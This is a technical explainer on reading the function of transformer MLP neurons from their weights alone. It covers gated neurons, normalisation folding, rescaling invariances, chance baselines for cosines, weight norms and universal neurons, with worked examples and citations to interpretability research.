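# Reading the function of transformer neurons from their weights alone

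## What a neuron's weights are and what it means to read them without inputs

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. An MLP layer consists of thousands of units called neurons. Training sets a few vectors for each neuron, and in some models also a single number called a bias. These don't change when the model later processes text. Weight-based neuron analysis is the attempt to work out what a neuron does from these fixed numbers, without running text through the model to see when the neuron responds.

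The MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Even GPT2-medium, a model of modest size, has 98,304 neurons, according to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024).

### The residual stream and the neuron

For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector from a learned table, and every attention and MLP layer adds its output to the stream. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it takes dot products with it, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector to it.

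The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also point out that, normalisation aside, rotating the stream together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single entry of a neuron's weight vector therefore means little. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the field mostly uses norms, dot products and cosines as measures.

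In the older, ungated design a neuron has an input weight w_in, an output weight w_out and a bias b. Given the normalised stream x, it computes

activation = σ(w_in · x + b)

and adds activation × w_out to the stream. The dot product is large when x points along w_in, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when x points away. The number inside the brackets is the pre-activation, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The layer as a whole may add an output bias as well, but that vector is the same at every token and belongs to no neuron in particular.

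Three choices of σ are common. ReLU returns the larger of z and 0. GELU returns zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Swish returns z/(1 + e^(−z)). GELU and Swish are smooth versions of ReLU, except that both dip slightly below zero for small negative inputs.

| Pre-activation z | ReLU | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
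| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

Most recent open models use gated neurons, which have a second reading vector, the gate weight w_gate. Leaving biases out, such a neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

to the stream. This is the SwiGLU design of the Llama and OLMo models; Google's Gemma models put GELU in the place of Swish and call the result GEGLU. An ungated ReLU neuron can only ever add a positive multiple of w_out. A gated neuron can add or subtract it, since w_in · x may take either sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note a symmetry that follows from the formula: reversing the signs of w_in and w_out together changes nothing. The sign of cos(w_in, w_out) survives that reversal and so carries information. The sign of cos(w_gate,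 w_out) flips with it, and on its own it carries none.

### Normalisation and token scores

The x in these formulas is the stream vector after layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Every step except the division is the same at every token, so analysts can absorb those steps into the next weight matrix, which is known as folding. The division gives every vector the same length before the learned scale is applied, so a neuron's activation depends on the stream's direction and hardly on its length. The neuron's output, however, is added to the unnormalised stream, so the same output has less effect where the stream vector is longer.

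After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's vector is that token's score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the multiplication is linear, the product of W_U and w_out gives how much one unit of the neuron's activation raises or lowers each token's score, leaving aside the final normalisation. Elhage and colleagues observe that this always holds for the last MLP layer. A neuron in an earlier layer has the same direct path to the scores, but later layers also read what it wrote and may amplify, transform or cancel it.

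### A neuron worked by hand

A two-dimensional example illustrates all of this. Its normalisation only rescales x to length √2, because subtracting the mean would leave very little of a two-dimensional vector. The neuron is an ungated GELU neuron with w_in = (2, 0), b = −1 and w_out = (−1, 1). The vocabulary has two tokens, A with unembedding vector (1, 0) and B with (0, 1).

Several of the neuron's properties can be calculated from its weights alone. The pre-activation is twice the first coordinate minus 1, so it is positive when that coordinate exceeds 0.5. The cosine between w_in and w_out is −2/(2√2), or about −0.71, so the neuron writes largely against the direction it reads. Each unit of activation lowers A's score by 1 and raises B's by 1.

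At x = (1, 1) the pre-activation is 1, the activation is 0.84, and the neuron adds (−0.84, 0.84). At x = (0.2, 1.4) the pre-activation is −0.6, GELU returns −0.16, and the neuron adds (0.16, −0.16), which is a small change in the opposite direction. The weights do not show how often either case occurs. If the rest of the model keeps the first coordinate near 1, the neuron is active on almost every token and behaves like a constant. If the coordinate is usually near 0.2 and jumps on certain words, the neuron detects those words.

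Now drop the bias and add a gate, w_gate = (0, 1), with Swish as the nonlinearity. Four inputs cover the possible combinations of sign:

| x | w_gate · x | w_in · x | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.46 | (−1.46, 1.46) |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −1.46 | (1.46, −1.46) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −0.54 | (0.54, −0.54) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 | 0.54 | (−0.54, 0.54) |

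When the gate product is positive, the neuron pushes the first coordinate towards zero and past it, whatever the coordinate's sign. When the gate product is slightly negative, the dip in Swish reverses the effect, and the neuron pushes the coordinate further from zero. The cosine is −0.71 in all four rows, but it describes only what the neuron does when the gate product is positive. Anyone who treats Swish as a ReLU will miss the reversal.

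### Three ways to study a neuron

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for viewing the activations of gated neurons, sorts earlier research into three kinds. Input-centred research investigates what makes a neuron activate, usually by running a model over a large body of text and collecting the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Output-centred research investigates the neuron's effect, for example by comparing w_out with the unembedding. Input-output research, the rarest kind, investigates the relation between what the neuron reads and what it writes.

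One neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B shows how the three fit together. When Gerstner and Schütze ran the model over 20 million tokens, the neuron's strongest activations came just before the word "review", such as at the line break after an e-book's description. The tokens its output weight promotes most are "review" and "Review", and its input-output cosine is 0.71. The neuron therefore seems to strengthen a prediction that the stream already contains. However, Gerstner and Schütze chose it from among the neurons whose output weights most sharply single out particular tokens, so it is poor evidence about an ordinary neuron.

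Weights are best suited to the second and third perspectives. The first also has a weights-only version, but it is weaker. Multiplying w_in by the token embeddings shows how much each token excites or inhibits the neuron directly through the stream. This accounts for much of the neuron's input in a single-layer model, but in a deep model most of the input comes from other layers, which the calculation leaves out.

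### What "without inputs" excludes

A static measure is any quantity computed from the model's parameters alone. These parameters include the neuron's own vectors, the embedding, the unembedding, the attention matrices and the learned scales of the normalisation layers. Measures that require running the model on text are not static. Examples are how often the neuron activates, its average activation, the examples that activate it most strongly, and the change in the model's loss after someone deletes the neuron.

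Some useful measures fall between those that use only weights and those that need inputs. Gerstner and Schütze score neurons by how far they lead an attention head to attend to the start-of-text token, following a definition by Gurnee and colleagues. The score depends on that token's key, a vector the head uses to compute how much to attend to the token, and getting the key requires running the model on one token. Since the first position in a text can attend only to itself, the key is the same whatever follows, so it is reasonable to treat it as another constant of the model.

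A method that uses a corpus average relies more on input data. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) relates each neuron's firing threshold to the alignment between its reading vector and a reference direction present in the residual stream at almost every token. In one layer, the resulting estimates of neurons' resting levels correlated at 0.95 with their measured average pre-activations. That is an impressive fit for so little data, but the reference direction is a mean taken over text, so a different corpus could shift it.

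In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) define their measure both with and without inputs. The version without inputs is the dot product of a neuron's input and output weights. The other version replaces the input weight with the neuron's average sensitivity to the stream over a panel of tokens, which brings in the slope of the nonlinearity and the effect of normalisation. In the ungated models they trained, the weights alone gave the sign of the relation. In gated models the two versions can disagree, because a gate that is usually slightly below zero reverses the sign of the averaged version, as in the lower rows of the table above.

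### Why anyone does this

The simplest reason to read weights without inputs is that it takes much less computing time. Gerstner and Schütze report that computing the weight cosines takes less than a minute per model on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation GPU. Collecting the strongest positive and negative activation examples for all neurons of OLMo-7B took them about 25 hours, plus about 45 seconds for each neuron they inspected. The fuller activation dataset behind *GLUScope*, which records all four sign combinations separately, took about five days on a single A100 data-centre GPU.

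The second reason is coverage, since a cosine can be computed for every one of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons. When Gerstner and Schütze applied the output-based roles of Gurnee and colleagues to the same model, with strict cut-offs, 349,521 neurons received no role. This contrast should be read with caution, because having a cosine for a neuron does not necessarily explain what the neuron does. In Gerstner and Schütze's own scheme of six input-output classes, more than half of the neurons fall in the class whose output resembles neither of the two directions they read.

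*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program, in terms that hold in every context. Weights suit this goal because they determine the direct effect of one unit on another wherever both occur, while activation examples cover only the texts that someone has run. The note also gives two obstacles. Single neurons often serve several unrelated features, and a large weight may connect components that never interact on real text.

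### From a footnote to surveys of whole models

The input-output idea first appeared as an aside by Elhage and colleagues, who were writing mainly about models without MLP layers and reported little success with neurons. In a note to their discussion of the residual stream, they remarked that some MLP neurons have very negative cosines between their input and output weights. They suggested that these neurons might do "memory management" by reading a direction and writing its negative to clear it, since space in the stream is scarce and whatever a layer writes stays there until something removes it. They added that the deletion might happen only in some contexts. They did not count these neurons or test the suggestion.

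In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues recorded four statistics for every neuron in GPT2-small, GPT2-medium and Pythia-160m. These were the input bias, the input-output cosine, the combined size of the two weight vectors and a measure of how sharply the output weight singles out particular tokens. They mainly wanted to know which neurons recur across models trained from different random starting points. A year later, Gerstner and Schütze made the cosine their main statistic and extended it to gated neurons in 12 models. In all 12, the median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

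*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used weights alone to rank neurons by how strongly they feed GPT-2's induction heads, the attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. It then tested the ranking by replacing neurons' activations with their averages. Replacing the top 1,000 removed 19.5% of the model's benefit from repetition, compared with 0.1% for random sets of the same size. Replacing only the top 100 removed less than 1%. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which uses weights to choose where to edit a model, says it is still unsettled whether raw neurons are an adequate unit of analysis.

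Oh and colleagues tested whether training produces the pairing of input and output weights at all. They kept both sets of vectors, shuffled which output weight went with which input weight 999 times, and each time recomputed a score for how symmetric the layer's response to small changes in the stream was. The trained pairing scored higher than every shuffle. In their 405-million-parameter models, 83.2% of neurons wrote against the direction they responded to, by the token-averaged version of the measure, compared with about half in an untrained model. This share is much larger than the 2021 footnote suggested, and it comes from ungated models. In the gated models that Gerstner and Schütze surveyed, neurons in the early-middle layers tend to write along the direction they respond to.

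## Making weight measures comparable across neurons, layers and models

Comparing two neurons, or a gated and an ungated model, is useful only if the measures depend on what the neurons compute. Raw weights are unsuitable because many settings of a neuron's weights give exactly the same behaviour, and because the normalisation layer before the MLP contains some of the parameters that determine what the neuron reads. Analysts also need to know how large a cosine similarity to expect by chance.

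### Different weights, same function

For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) equals c × ReLU(z). Multiplying a ReLU neuron's w_in and b by c therefore multiplies its activation by c, and dividing w_out by c cancels the change exactly. For example, a neuron with w_in = (2, 0), b = −1 and w_out = (−1, 1) does the same thing as one with w_in = (20, 0), b = −10 and w_out = (−0.1, 0.1). A ranking by input norm would place the two far apart, even though the model behaves identically with either one.

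In a gated neuron, w_in can be multiplied by any nonzero c if w_out is divided by c, because the neuron's output is proportional to w_in · x. The joint sign reversal is the case c = −1. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states this for a whole layer, with a separate factor for each neuron. Rescaling w_gate changes the function because, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, Swish(cz) is not c × Swish(z). A gated neuron therefore has one free scale, as a ReLU neuron does, but it affects only the linear one of its two reading vectors.

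GELU neurons fall in between. Scaling the pre-activation by c and dividing the result by c turns zΦ(z) into zΦ(cz), a difference of z(Φ(cz) − Φ(z)). The difference is zero at z = 0 and shrinks toward zero when z is large in either direction. For c = 2 it peaks at about 0.14, near z = 1 and z = −1. At z = 1 the activation goes from 0.84 to 0.98, while at z = 3 it stays at 3.00. So in GPT-2 and Pythia models the input norm has some effect of its own, because it sets how sharply the neuron switches on, but it is mostly interchangeable with the output norm. Treating the two as interchangeable is least accurate for neurons whose pre-activations stay close to zero. The norm of w_gate is likewise mostly interchangeable with the norms of the other two vectors, since Swish also resembles ReLU when its input is large.

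The order of the neurons within a layer is also arbitrary, so neuron 500 in one model has no special relation to neuron 500 in another. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that permuting a SwiGLU layer's neurons preserves its function, but a general rotation among them does not. It therefore makes sense to speak of individual neurons, even though single entries of their weight vectors mean little.

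The following table shows how rescaling affects the common measures. The entries hold because the factors c and 1/c cancel in a product of norms, and because positive factors leave a cosine unchanged, while reversing the sign of exactly one of its two vectors reverses its sign.

| Quantity | ReLU neuron | Gated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w_in‖ or ‖w_out‖ alone | changes | changes |
| ‖w_in‖ × ‖w_out‖ | fixed | fixed |
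| ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖² | changes | changes |
| ‖w_gate‖ | – | fixed |
| b | changes | – |
| b / ‖w_in‖ | fixed | – |
| cos(w_in, w_out) | fixed | fixed |
| cos(w_gate, w_in) and cos(w_gate, w_out) | – | sizes fixed, signs flip together |
| cos(w_out, a token's unembedding vector) | fixed | size fixed, sign flips |

Gurnee and colleagues measured weight size by the sum of squares in the third row. Norms of 4 and 1 give a sum of 17 and norms of 2 and 2 give 8, but the product is 4 in both cases. Weight decay penalises the sum of squares and so pushes the two norms towards balance. In models trained with it, the sum and the product probably rank neurons in much the same order, but the product is still the safer choice.

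The last row implies that, for gated neurons, w_out alone doesn't determine whether the neuron promotes or suppresses a token, because that also depends on the sign of the activation.

The signs of a neuron's weights can easily mislead, as with neuron 9634 in the final layer of OLMo-7B. Gerstner and Schütze describe its gate and input weights as highly similar, both pointing away from the direction for "again", and its output weight as pointing towards "again". An earlier account put the cosine between the gate and input weights at −0.72, with the output weight pointing away from "again". The extreme activations also changed sign, from 5.12 and −3.48 in the earlier account to −5.12 and 3.48 in the later one. These differences are consistent with a reversal of both w_in and w_out. Reversing both vectors whenever cos(w_gate, w_in) is negative prevents this confusion, and the later description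 is consistent with that convention.

Rescaling doesn't change the function of a finished network, but it does affect training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) derives that multiplying w_in by c and dividing w_out by c divides the gradient of w_in by c and multiplies the gradient of w_out by c. Importance scores that use the size of either gradient therefore change under rescaling, but the dot product of a weight vector with its own gradient does not.

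*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports that this can have a large effect in practice. In a 48-layer SwiGLU model with 63.3 million parameters and rescaled MLP weights, ordinary training and an alternative recipe called SAGGS+P ended 34.78 points apart in validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error, though each was run only once. The split between a neuron's two norms may therefore partly reflect how the model was initialised and optimised, and a measure of the neuron's function should exclude it.

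### Folding the normalisation layer into the weights

Let n be the stream vector after LayerNorm's subtraction and division, γ the learned scale (also called the gain) and β the learned bias. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the neuron's pre-activation is

w_in · (γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (γ ⊙ w_in) · n + (b + w_in · β)

The right-hand side describes a neuron that reads n directly, with effective input weight γ ⊙ w_in and effective bias b + w_in · β. For a whole layer, the effective weight matrix is W_in diag(γ) and the effective bias vector is b + W_in β. In a gated neuron, the gain γ also multiplies w_gate.

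Folding removes another source of arbitrariness. A model would behave identically if one entry of γ and β were doubled and the matching entry of every reading vector in the layer were halved. This change would alter the raw norm of w_gate, which the neuron's own rescaling leaves fixed, but not the norm after folding.

The next step is to centre the effective input weight by subtracting its average entry from every entry, which removes its component along the all-ones direction. This does not change the neuron's activation, because the entries of n always sum to zero. An analyst can also centre w_out, because every later component applies LayerNorm before it reads the stream, and LayerNorm discards the all-ones direction. Folding has to come before centring, because multiplying by γ changes the average.

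Gurnee and colleagues perform all these steps. They also centre the unembedding, since adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Their stated aim is to remove components that don't matter, so that cosines and similar measures average to zero.

In a three-dimensional example, a neuron has w_in = (4, 1, 1), b = −1 and w_out = (3, 0, 0). The normalisation layer has γ = (0.25, 2, 1) and β = (0.5, 0, 0).

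| Stage | Input weight | Bias | Output weight | cos(w_in, w_out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (4, 1, 1) | −1 | (3, 0, 0) | 0.94 |
| Folded | (1, 2, 1) | 1 | (3, 0, 0) | 0.41 |
| Folded and centred | (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 1 | (2, −1, −1) | −0.50 |

For the stream vector (0, 1, −1), all three rows give a pre-activation of 2.22. The neuron responds when the second coordinate exceeds the average of the other two, writes partly against that direction, and has a bias that favours activation. From the raw weights, it would appear to reinforce what it reads and to need a strong input before it activates. The example exaggerates the effect of centring, which removes one direction out of three here but only one out of 768 in GPT2-small. The effect of the gain depends on how unequal the entries of γ are and doesn't shrink with width in the same way.

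Published cosines don't all include the gain. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) classifies neurons in gated models as strengthening or weakening by the sign of the dot product between their reading and writing weights, with each entry multiplied by the gain. It notes that this dot product, not the raw cosine, enters the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in the stream. But the read-write cosines it reports don't include the gain. The weighted and unweighted values can differ in sign, as the table above shows, so comparing results across papers requires checking whether each one includes the gain.

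### What differs under RMSNorm

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by a gain γ. It subtracts no mean and adds no bias, so folding only requires multiplying w_gate and w_in by γ. Centring these weights would change the model, because a stream vector can have a nonzero mean under RMSNorm and later layers can read it. If the example neuron sat behind an RMSNorm with the same gain, its cosine would be 0.41. Centring the unembedding across the vocabulary is still valid because it relies only on the softmax.

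Some models need a further step on the output side. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists the vector that a neuron writes in several gated models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it is the neuron's column of the output matrix. Gemma-2-9b-it has a second normalisation layer after the MLP, whose gain multiplies that column. Code written for Llama may well run on Gemma-2 without an error but return the wrong cosines. This second layer also divides the MLP's summed output by its root mean square, so how much one neuron adds depends on the other neurons' activity at the same token. A neuron's folded output weight still gives the direction of the write, but its norm is informative only relative to other neurons in that layer.

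### How large a cosine chance produces

The cosine between two independent random directions in d dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. Rotating both directions so that the first lies along an axis doesn't change their cosine, which then equals the first coordinate of a random unit vector. By symmetry, that coordinate has mean zero, and its square averages 1/d because the squares of all d coordinates sum to 1.

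Here d is the width of the residual stream, not the number of neurons. The standard deviation is 0.036 for GPT2-small (d = 768), 0.031 for GPT2-medium (d = 1,024) and 0.018 at a width of 3,072. A given cosine is therefore less likely to arise by chance in a wider model. For example, a cosine of 0.06 is 1.7 standard deviations from zero in GPT2-small and 3.3 at a width of 3,072. Some classifications of gated neurons use a cut-off of 0.5, which is 16 standard deviations from zero at d = 1,024. This selects for strong alignment and is far stricter than needed to exclude chance.

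Surveys compute many cosines and then look at the largest, which tends to be higher by chance the more they compute. Among 98,304 random pairs of vectors at d = 1,024, one for each neuron in GPT2-medium, the largest absolute cosine would be about 0.14. If GPT-2's 50,257 token vectors pointed in random directions, a random output vector would have a cosine of about 0.13 with its best match. Every neuron has a top token, so that token's cosine means little unless it exceeds this chance level.

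### Baselines taken from the layer itself

Trained weights don't point in random directions. Suppose every input weight in a layer has a cosine of 0.4 with some common direction, every output weight has a cosine of −0.5 with it, and the remaining parts are random. The cosine between any input weight and any output weight then averages −0.20. That is more than six standard deviations from zero at d = 1,024, but it doesn't depend on which input weight belongs to which output weight.

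Shared directions also widen the spread of the cosines. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, the mean squared cosine over all pairings of input and output vectors is the trace of C_in C_out, where C_in is the average of w_in w_inᵀ over the layer and C_out is the same average for the output weights. If the vectors spread evenly over all d dimensions, the trace is 1/d, the same as for random vectors. If both sets spread evenly over the same 100 dimensions, the trace is 1/100, and cosines of 0.1 are ordinary however wide the model is.

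A stricter baseline pairs the input weight of one neuron with the output weight of another in the same layer. These mismatched pairs have the same shared directions as the real ones but lack the link that comes from belonging to one neuron. A GPT2-medium layer has 4,096 neurons, which give nearly 16.8 million mismatched pairs, and a single matrix multiplication computes all their cosines. The analyst can then rank a neuron's own cosine against the 4,095 cosines between its input weight and the other neurons' output weights.

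Mismatched pairs show whether a given cosine is unusual. Oh and colleagues distinguish this comparison from their own one-to-one shuffling test, which evaluates the layer's whole assignment at once and doesn't identify which neurons are responsible for the result.

Gated neurons need extra care here because their sign is free. Reversing both w_in and w_out for one neuron doesn't change the cosine between them, but it flips the sign of that neuron's cosines with every other neuron in the layer. If the signs are arbitrary, mismatched cosines may average to zero even when the layer has a strong common direction. The analyst should therefore fix the signs first or compare absolute values. According to Oh and colleagues, earlier work on gated models removed the gate's sign in this way before comparing with mismatched pairs.

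The stricter baseline can also miss real erasure when a whole layer performs it. If all the neurons in a layer help to erase one common direction, mismatched pairs have negative cosines just as real pairs do, so the real pairs don't stand out. It is therefore worth reporting the average of the mismatched cosines along with each neuron's distance from it.

Any baseline should go through the same selection as the real data. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they looked for neurons that recur across separately trained copies of GPT-2. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation between its activations and those of any neuron in another copy. A maximum over thousands of candidates is high even by chance, so they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons in place of the neurons themselves and subtracted the result. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had an average excess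 correlation above 0.5. Their test compared activations, but the same reasoning applies to searches for the nearest token or the most similar weight vector.

### Ranking neurons within their layer

Typical norms and cosines differ from layer to layer, so ranking neurons from all layers together can mostly sort them by depth. Gurnee and colleagues therefore report each measure as a percentile within the layer, the share of the layer's neurons with a lower value. Percentiles put quantities with different units on one scale, allow comparisons between models, and don't change when a measure is multiplied by the same factor throughout a layer.

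However, percentiles discard the size of the values they rank. Every layer has a top 1%, about 41 neurons in GPT2-medium, even if all its neurons are nearly alike. Ranking within each layer also hides differences between layers. Where most cosines are negative, a neuron can reach the 90th percentile with a cosine close to zero, so the raw value should be reported with the percentile.

A high percentile alone also doesn't establish that a neuron represents a concept. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) studied neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. They measured the kurtosis of each neuron's token scores, which is high when a few tokens have scores far from the rest. Compared with random neurons from the same layers, the median concept neuron was at the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B. The two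 groups are clearly separated, but OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons in each layer, so about 550 per layer lie above the 95th percentile, and half of the known concept neurons lie at or below it. Kurtosis can still shorten a list of candidates considerably.

### The whole sweep

A survey of a model's neurons by their weights can proceed in this order:

1. Preprocess the weights. Find out which normalisation the model uses, fold its parameters into w_in and w_gate, and fold any gain that follows the MLP into w_out. Centre the reading and writing weights only under LayerNorm. In gated models, fix the signs. Then run the original and the processed model on a short text. The token probabilities should agree up to rounding error, and a larger difference points to a mistake in the folding.

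2. Compute measures that survive rescaling, such as the product of the norms, the input-output cosine, the norm of w_gate in gated neurons, and the effective bias divided by the input norm in ungated ones. Add the statistics of the output weight's token scores.

3. Compare each cosine with a baseline. The figure 1/√d serves as a quick first check, and mismatched pairs from the same layer give the result to rely on.

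4. Convert each measure to a percentile within its layer, and keep the raw value.

5. Flag outliers, preferably on combinations of measures. When Gurnee and colleagues inspected the neurons with the largest norms in GPT2-medium, most turned out to respond to the start of the text and held little interest. The neuron with the 15th largest norm stood out because it also had the least varied effect on token scores of any neuron in the model.

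6. Test the flagged neurons on text, against ordinary neurons from the same part of the model. For the neuron just mentioned, Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at chosen values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers, leaving out any with a very large norm or a very uniform effect on the scores. For gated neurons, examine each combination of signs separately. In the "again" neuron of OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found the most interpretable activations where the gate and input products were both negative. These never exceeded 1.58, so a list of the neuron's strongest activations would have left them out.

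## Weight norms and the neurons they single out

The norm of a weight vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A quick way to survey a model is to list the neurons whose weight vectors have the largest norms. Gurnee and colleagues used such a list to find a neuron in GPT2-medium that makes the model less confident while hardly changing how it ranks the possible next tokens.

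Four measures of size are in common use:

| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| ‖w_in‖ | how fast the pre-activation changes as the stream moves along w_in |
| ‖w_out‖ | how far one unit of activation moves the stream |
| ‖w_in‖ × ‖w_out‖ | the neuron's overall strength, however the two vectors share it |
| ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖² | what weight decay charges for the neuron during training |

Because (‖w_in‖ − ‖w_out‖)² cannot be negative, ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖² is always at least 2‖w_in‖‖w_out‖. The two are equal when the norms match. In a gated neuron, the sum of squares also includes ‖w_gate‖².

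Folding complicates the last measure, because weight decay acts on the raw weights. The three-dimensional neuron in the folding example above has a squared input norm of 18 before folding and 6 after. The folded norm describes what the neuron computes, but summing the squared folded weights only approximates the penalty that weight decay applied during training.

### The weight-decay argument

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In its classical form, it is the same as training on the loss plus λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights, where λ is a small constant.

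Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weight norms from 4 and 1 to 2 and 2 keeps its function but cuts the sum of their squares from 17 to 8. This is the smallest possible sum for norms whose product is 4, because the sum of squares is always at least twice the product. Training can therefore reduce the sum by 9 without changing the model's predictions, but can reduce it below 8 only by weakening the neuron.

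The penalty on squared weights gives a lower limit on a neuron's usefulness, at least in the ideal case where the trained weights have the lowest possible total of loss and penalty. Deleting a neuron reduces the penalty by λ/2 times the sum of its squared weights. Since the total cannot fall, the loss must rise by at least that much, and this minimum rise grows with the neuron's norm. Gurnee and colleagues used an informal version of this argument to guide where they looked, expecting neurons with large norms to be more interesting or important because they add more to the penalty.

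Real training differs from the ideal case in two ways. It stops well short of the lowest possible total, and most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser for which weight decay is no longer a penalty on the loss. AdamW divides each entry's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size and applies the shrinkage separately. With learning rate η, one step is roughly

w ← w − ηu − ηλw

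where u is the rescaled gradient, with a typical size of about 1 whether the raw gradient is large or small.

If u is pure noise, its random steps and the shrinkage balance when an entry has a typical size of √(η/2λ). With η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, that is about 0.055 per entry, or a norm of about 1.75 for a vector with 1,024 entries. So a neuron can keep a moderate norm without doing anything useful. If u always has the same sign, the entry grows until it reaches 1/λ, which is 10. A long weight vector under AdamW is therefore evidence that the gradient kept pointing the same way over many steps. It is weaker evidence of how much damage deleting the neuron would do, because small and large steady gradients lead to the same norm. The same caution applies to Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the update across a whole weight matrix, because it also discards the gradient's overall size.

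### What deletion removes

Researchers usually measure a neuron's importance by ablation, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average over some text. Replacing the activation n with its average n̄ adds (n̄ − n) × w_out to the stream. For a ReLU neuron, n equals ‖w_in‖ × a, where a is the activation the neuron would have if w_in and b were both divided by ‖w_in‖. The typical size of the change is then

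‖w_in‖ × ‖w_out‖ × (standard deviation of a)

Only the first two factors come from the weights. Suppose a neuron with a norm product of 4 has a = 1 on one token in a thousand and a = 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of a is then 0.032, so replacing a with its mean typically moves the stream by 0.13. If a second neuron has a norm product of only 1 but has a = 1 on half of all tokens and a = 0 on the rest, the same replacement typically moves the stream by 0.5, about four times as far.

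The damage also depends on how sensitive the loss is to a change in that direction. Norms are therefore likely to predict damage best among neurons in the same layer that activate about equally often. A direct test would ablate each neuron in a layer and compare the damage with the norms. The evidence so far is less direct, and much of it concerns neurons that recur across separately trained models.

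### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of text and called a neuron universal if its average excess correlation was above 0.5. About 1.3% of neurons met this threshold in GPT2-medium and in Pythia-160m, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues note that the choice of 0.5 is arbitrary, so these percentages are useful mainly for comparing models under the same threshold.

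Compared with the rest of their layer, universal neurons usually have large weight norms and strongly negative input biases, and they activate less often. Their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single feature. The pre-activations of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve.

Many of the universal neurons also have a clear interpretation. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word. Others respond to the previous token, position in the text, grammatical features such as negation and plurals, or topics. For 18 of the 26 letters, GPT2-medium has a universal neuron that responds most strongly to that letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. In this group at least, neurons with large norms tend to have functions that recur across training runs.

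Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied five GPT2-small models at three checkpoints during training, using 5 million tokens at each. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to more than 90% in the last two layers. Most universal neurons therefore appear in the first quarter of training and stay universal.

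Nandan and colleagues also set the activations of all universal neurons to zero, which substantially raised the loss and changed the model's predictions. The first layer accounted for far more of this effect than any deeper layer. This result and the large norms that Gurnee and colleagues found are together consistent with the weight-decay argument. But Nandan and colleagues chose the neurons by correlation, not by norm, so their experiment doesn't show that choosing by norm would have found the neurons whose removal harms the model.

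The comparison group is also hard to interpret. Nandan and colleagues report that deleting all the non-universal neurons changed very little. Taken literally, this means GPT2-small works almost normally with about 94% of its MLP neurons switched off. That seems implausible, so perhaps they deleted a smaller group than the description suggests.

GPT2-small has a higher share of universal neurons than GPT2-medium, so Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether the share falls as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of models of similar size on about 10 million tokens and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron.

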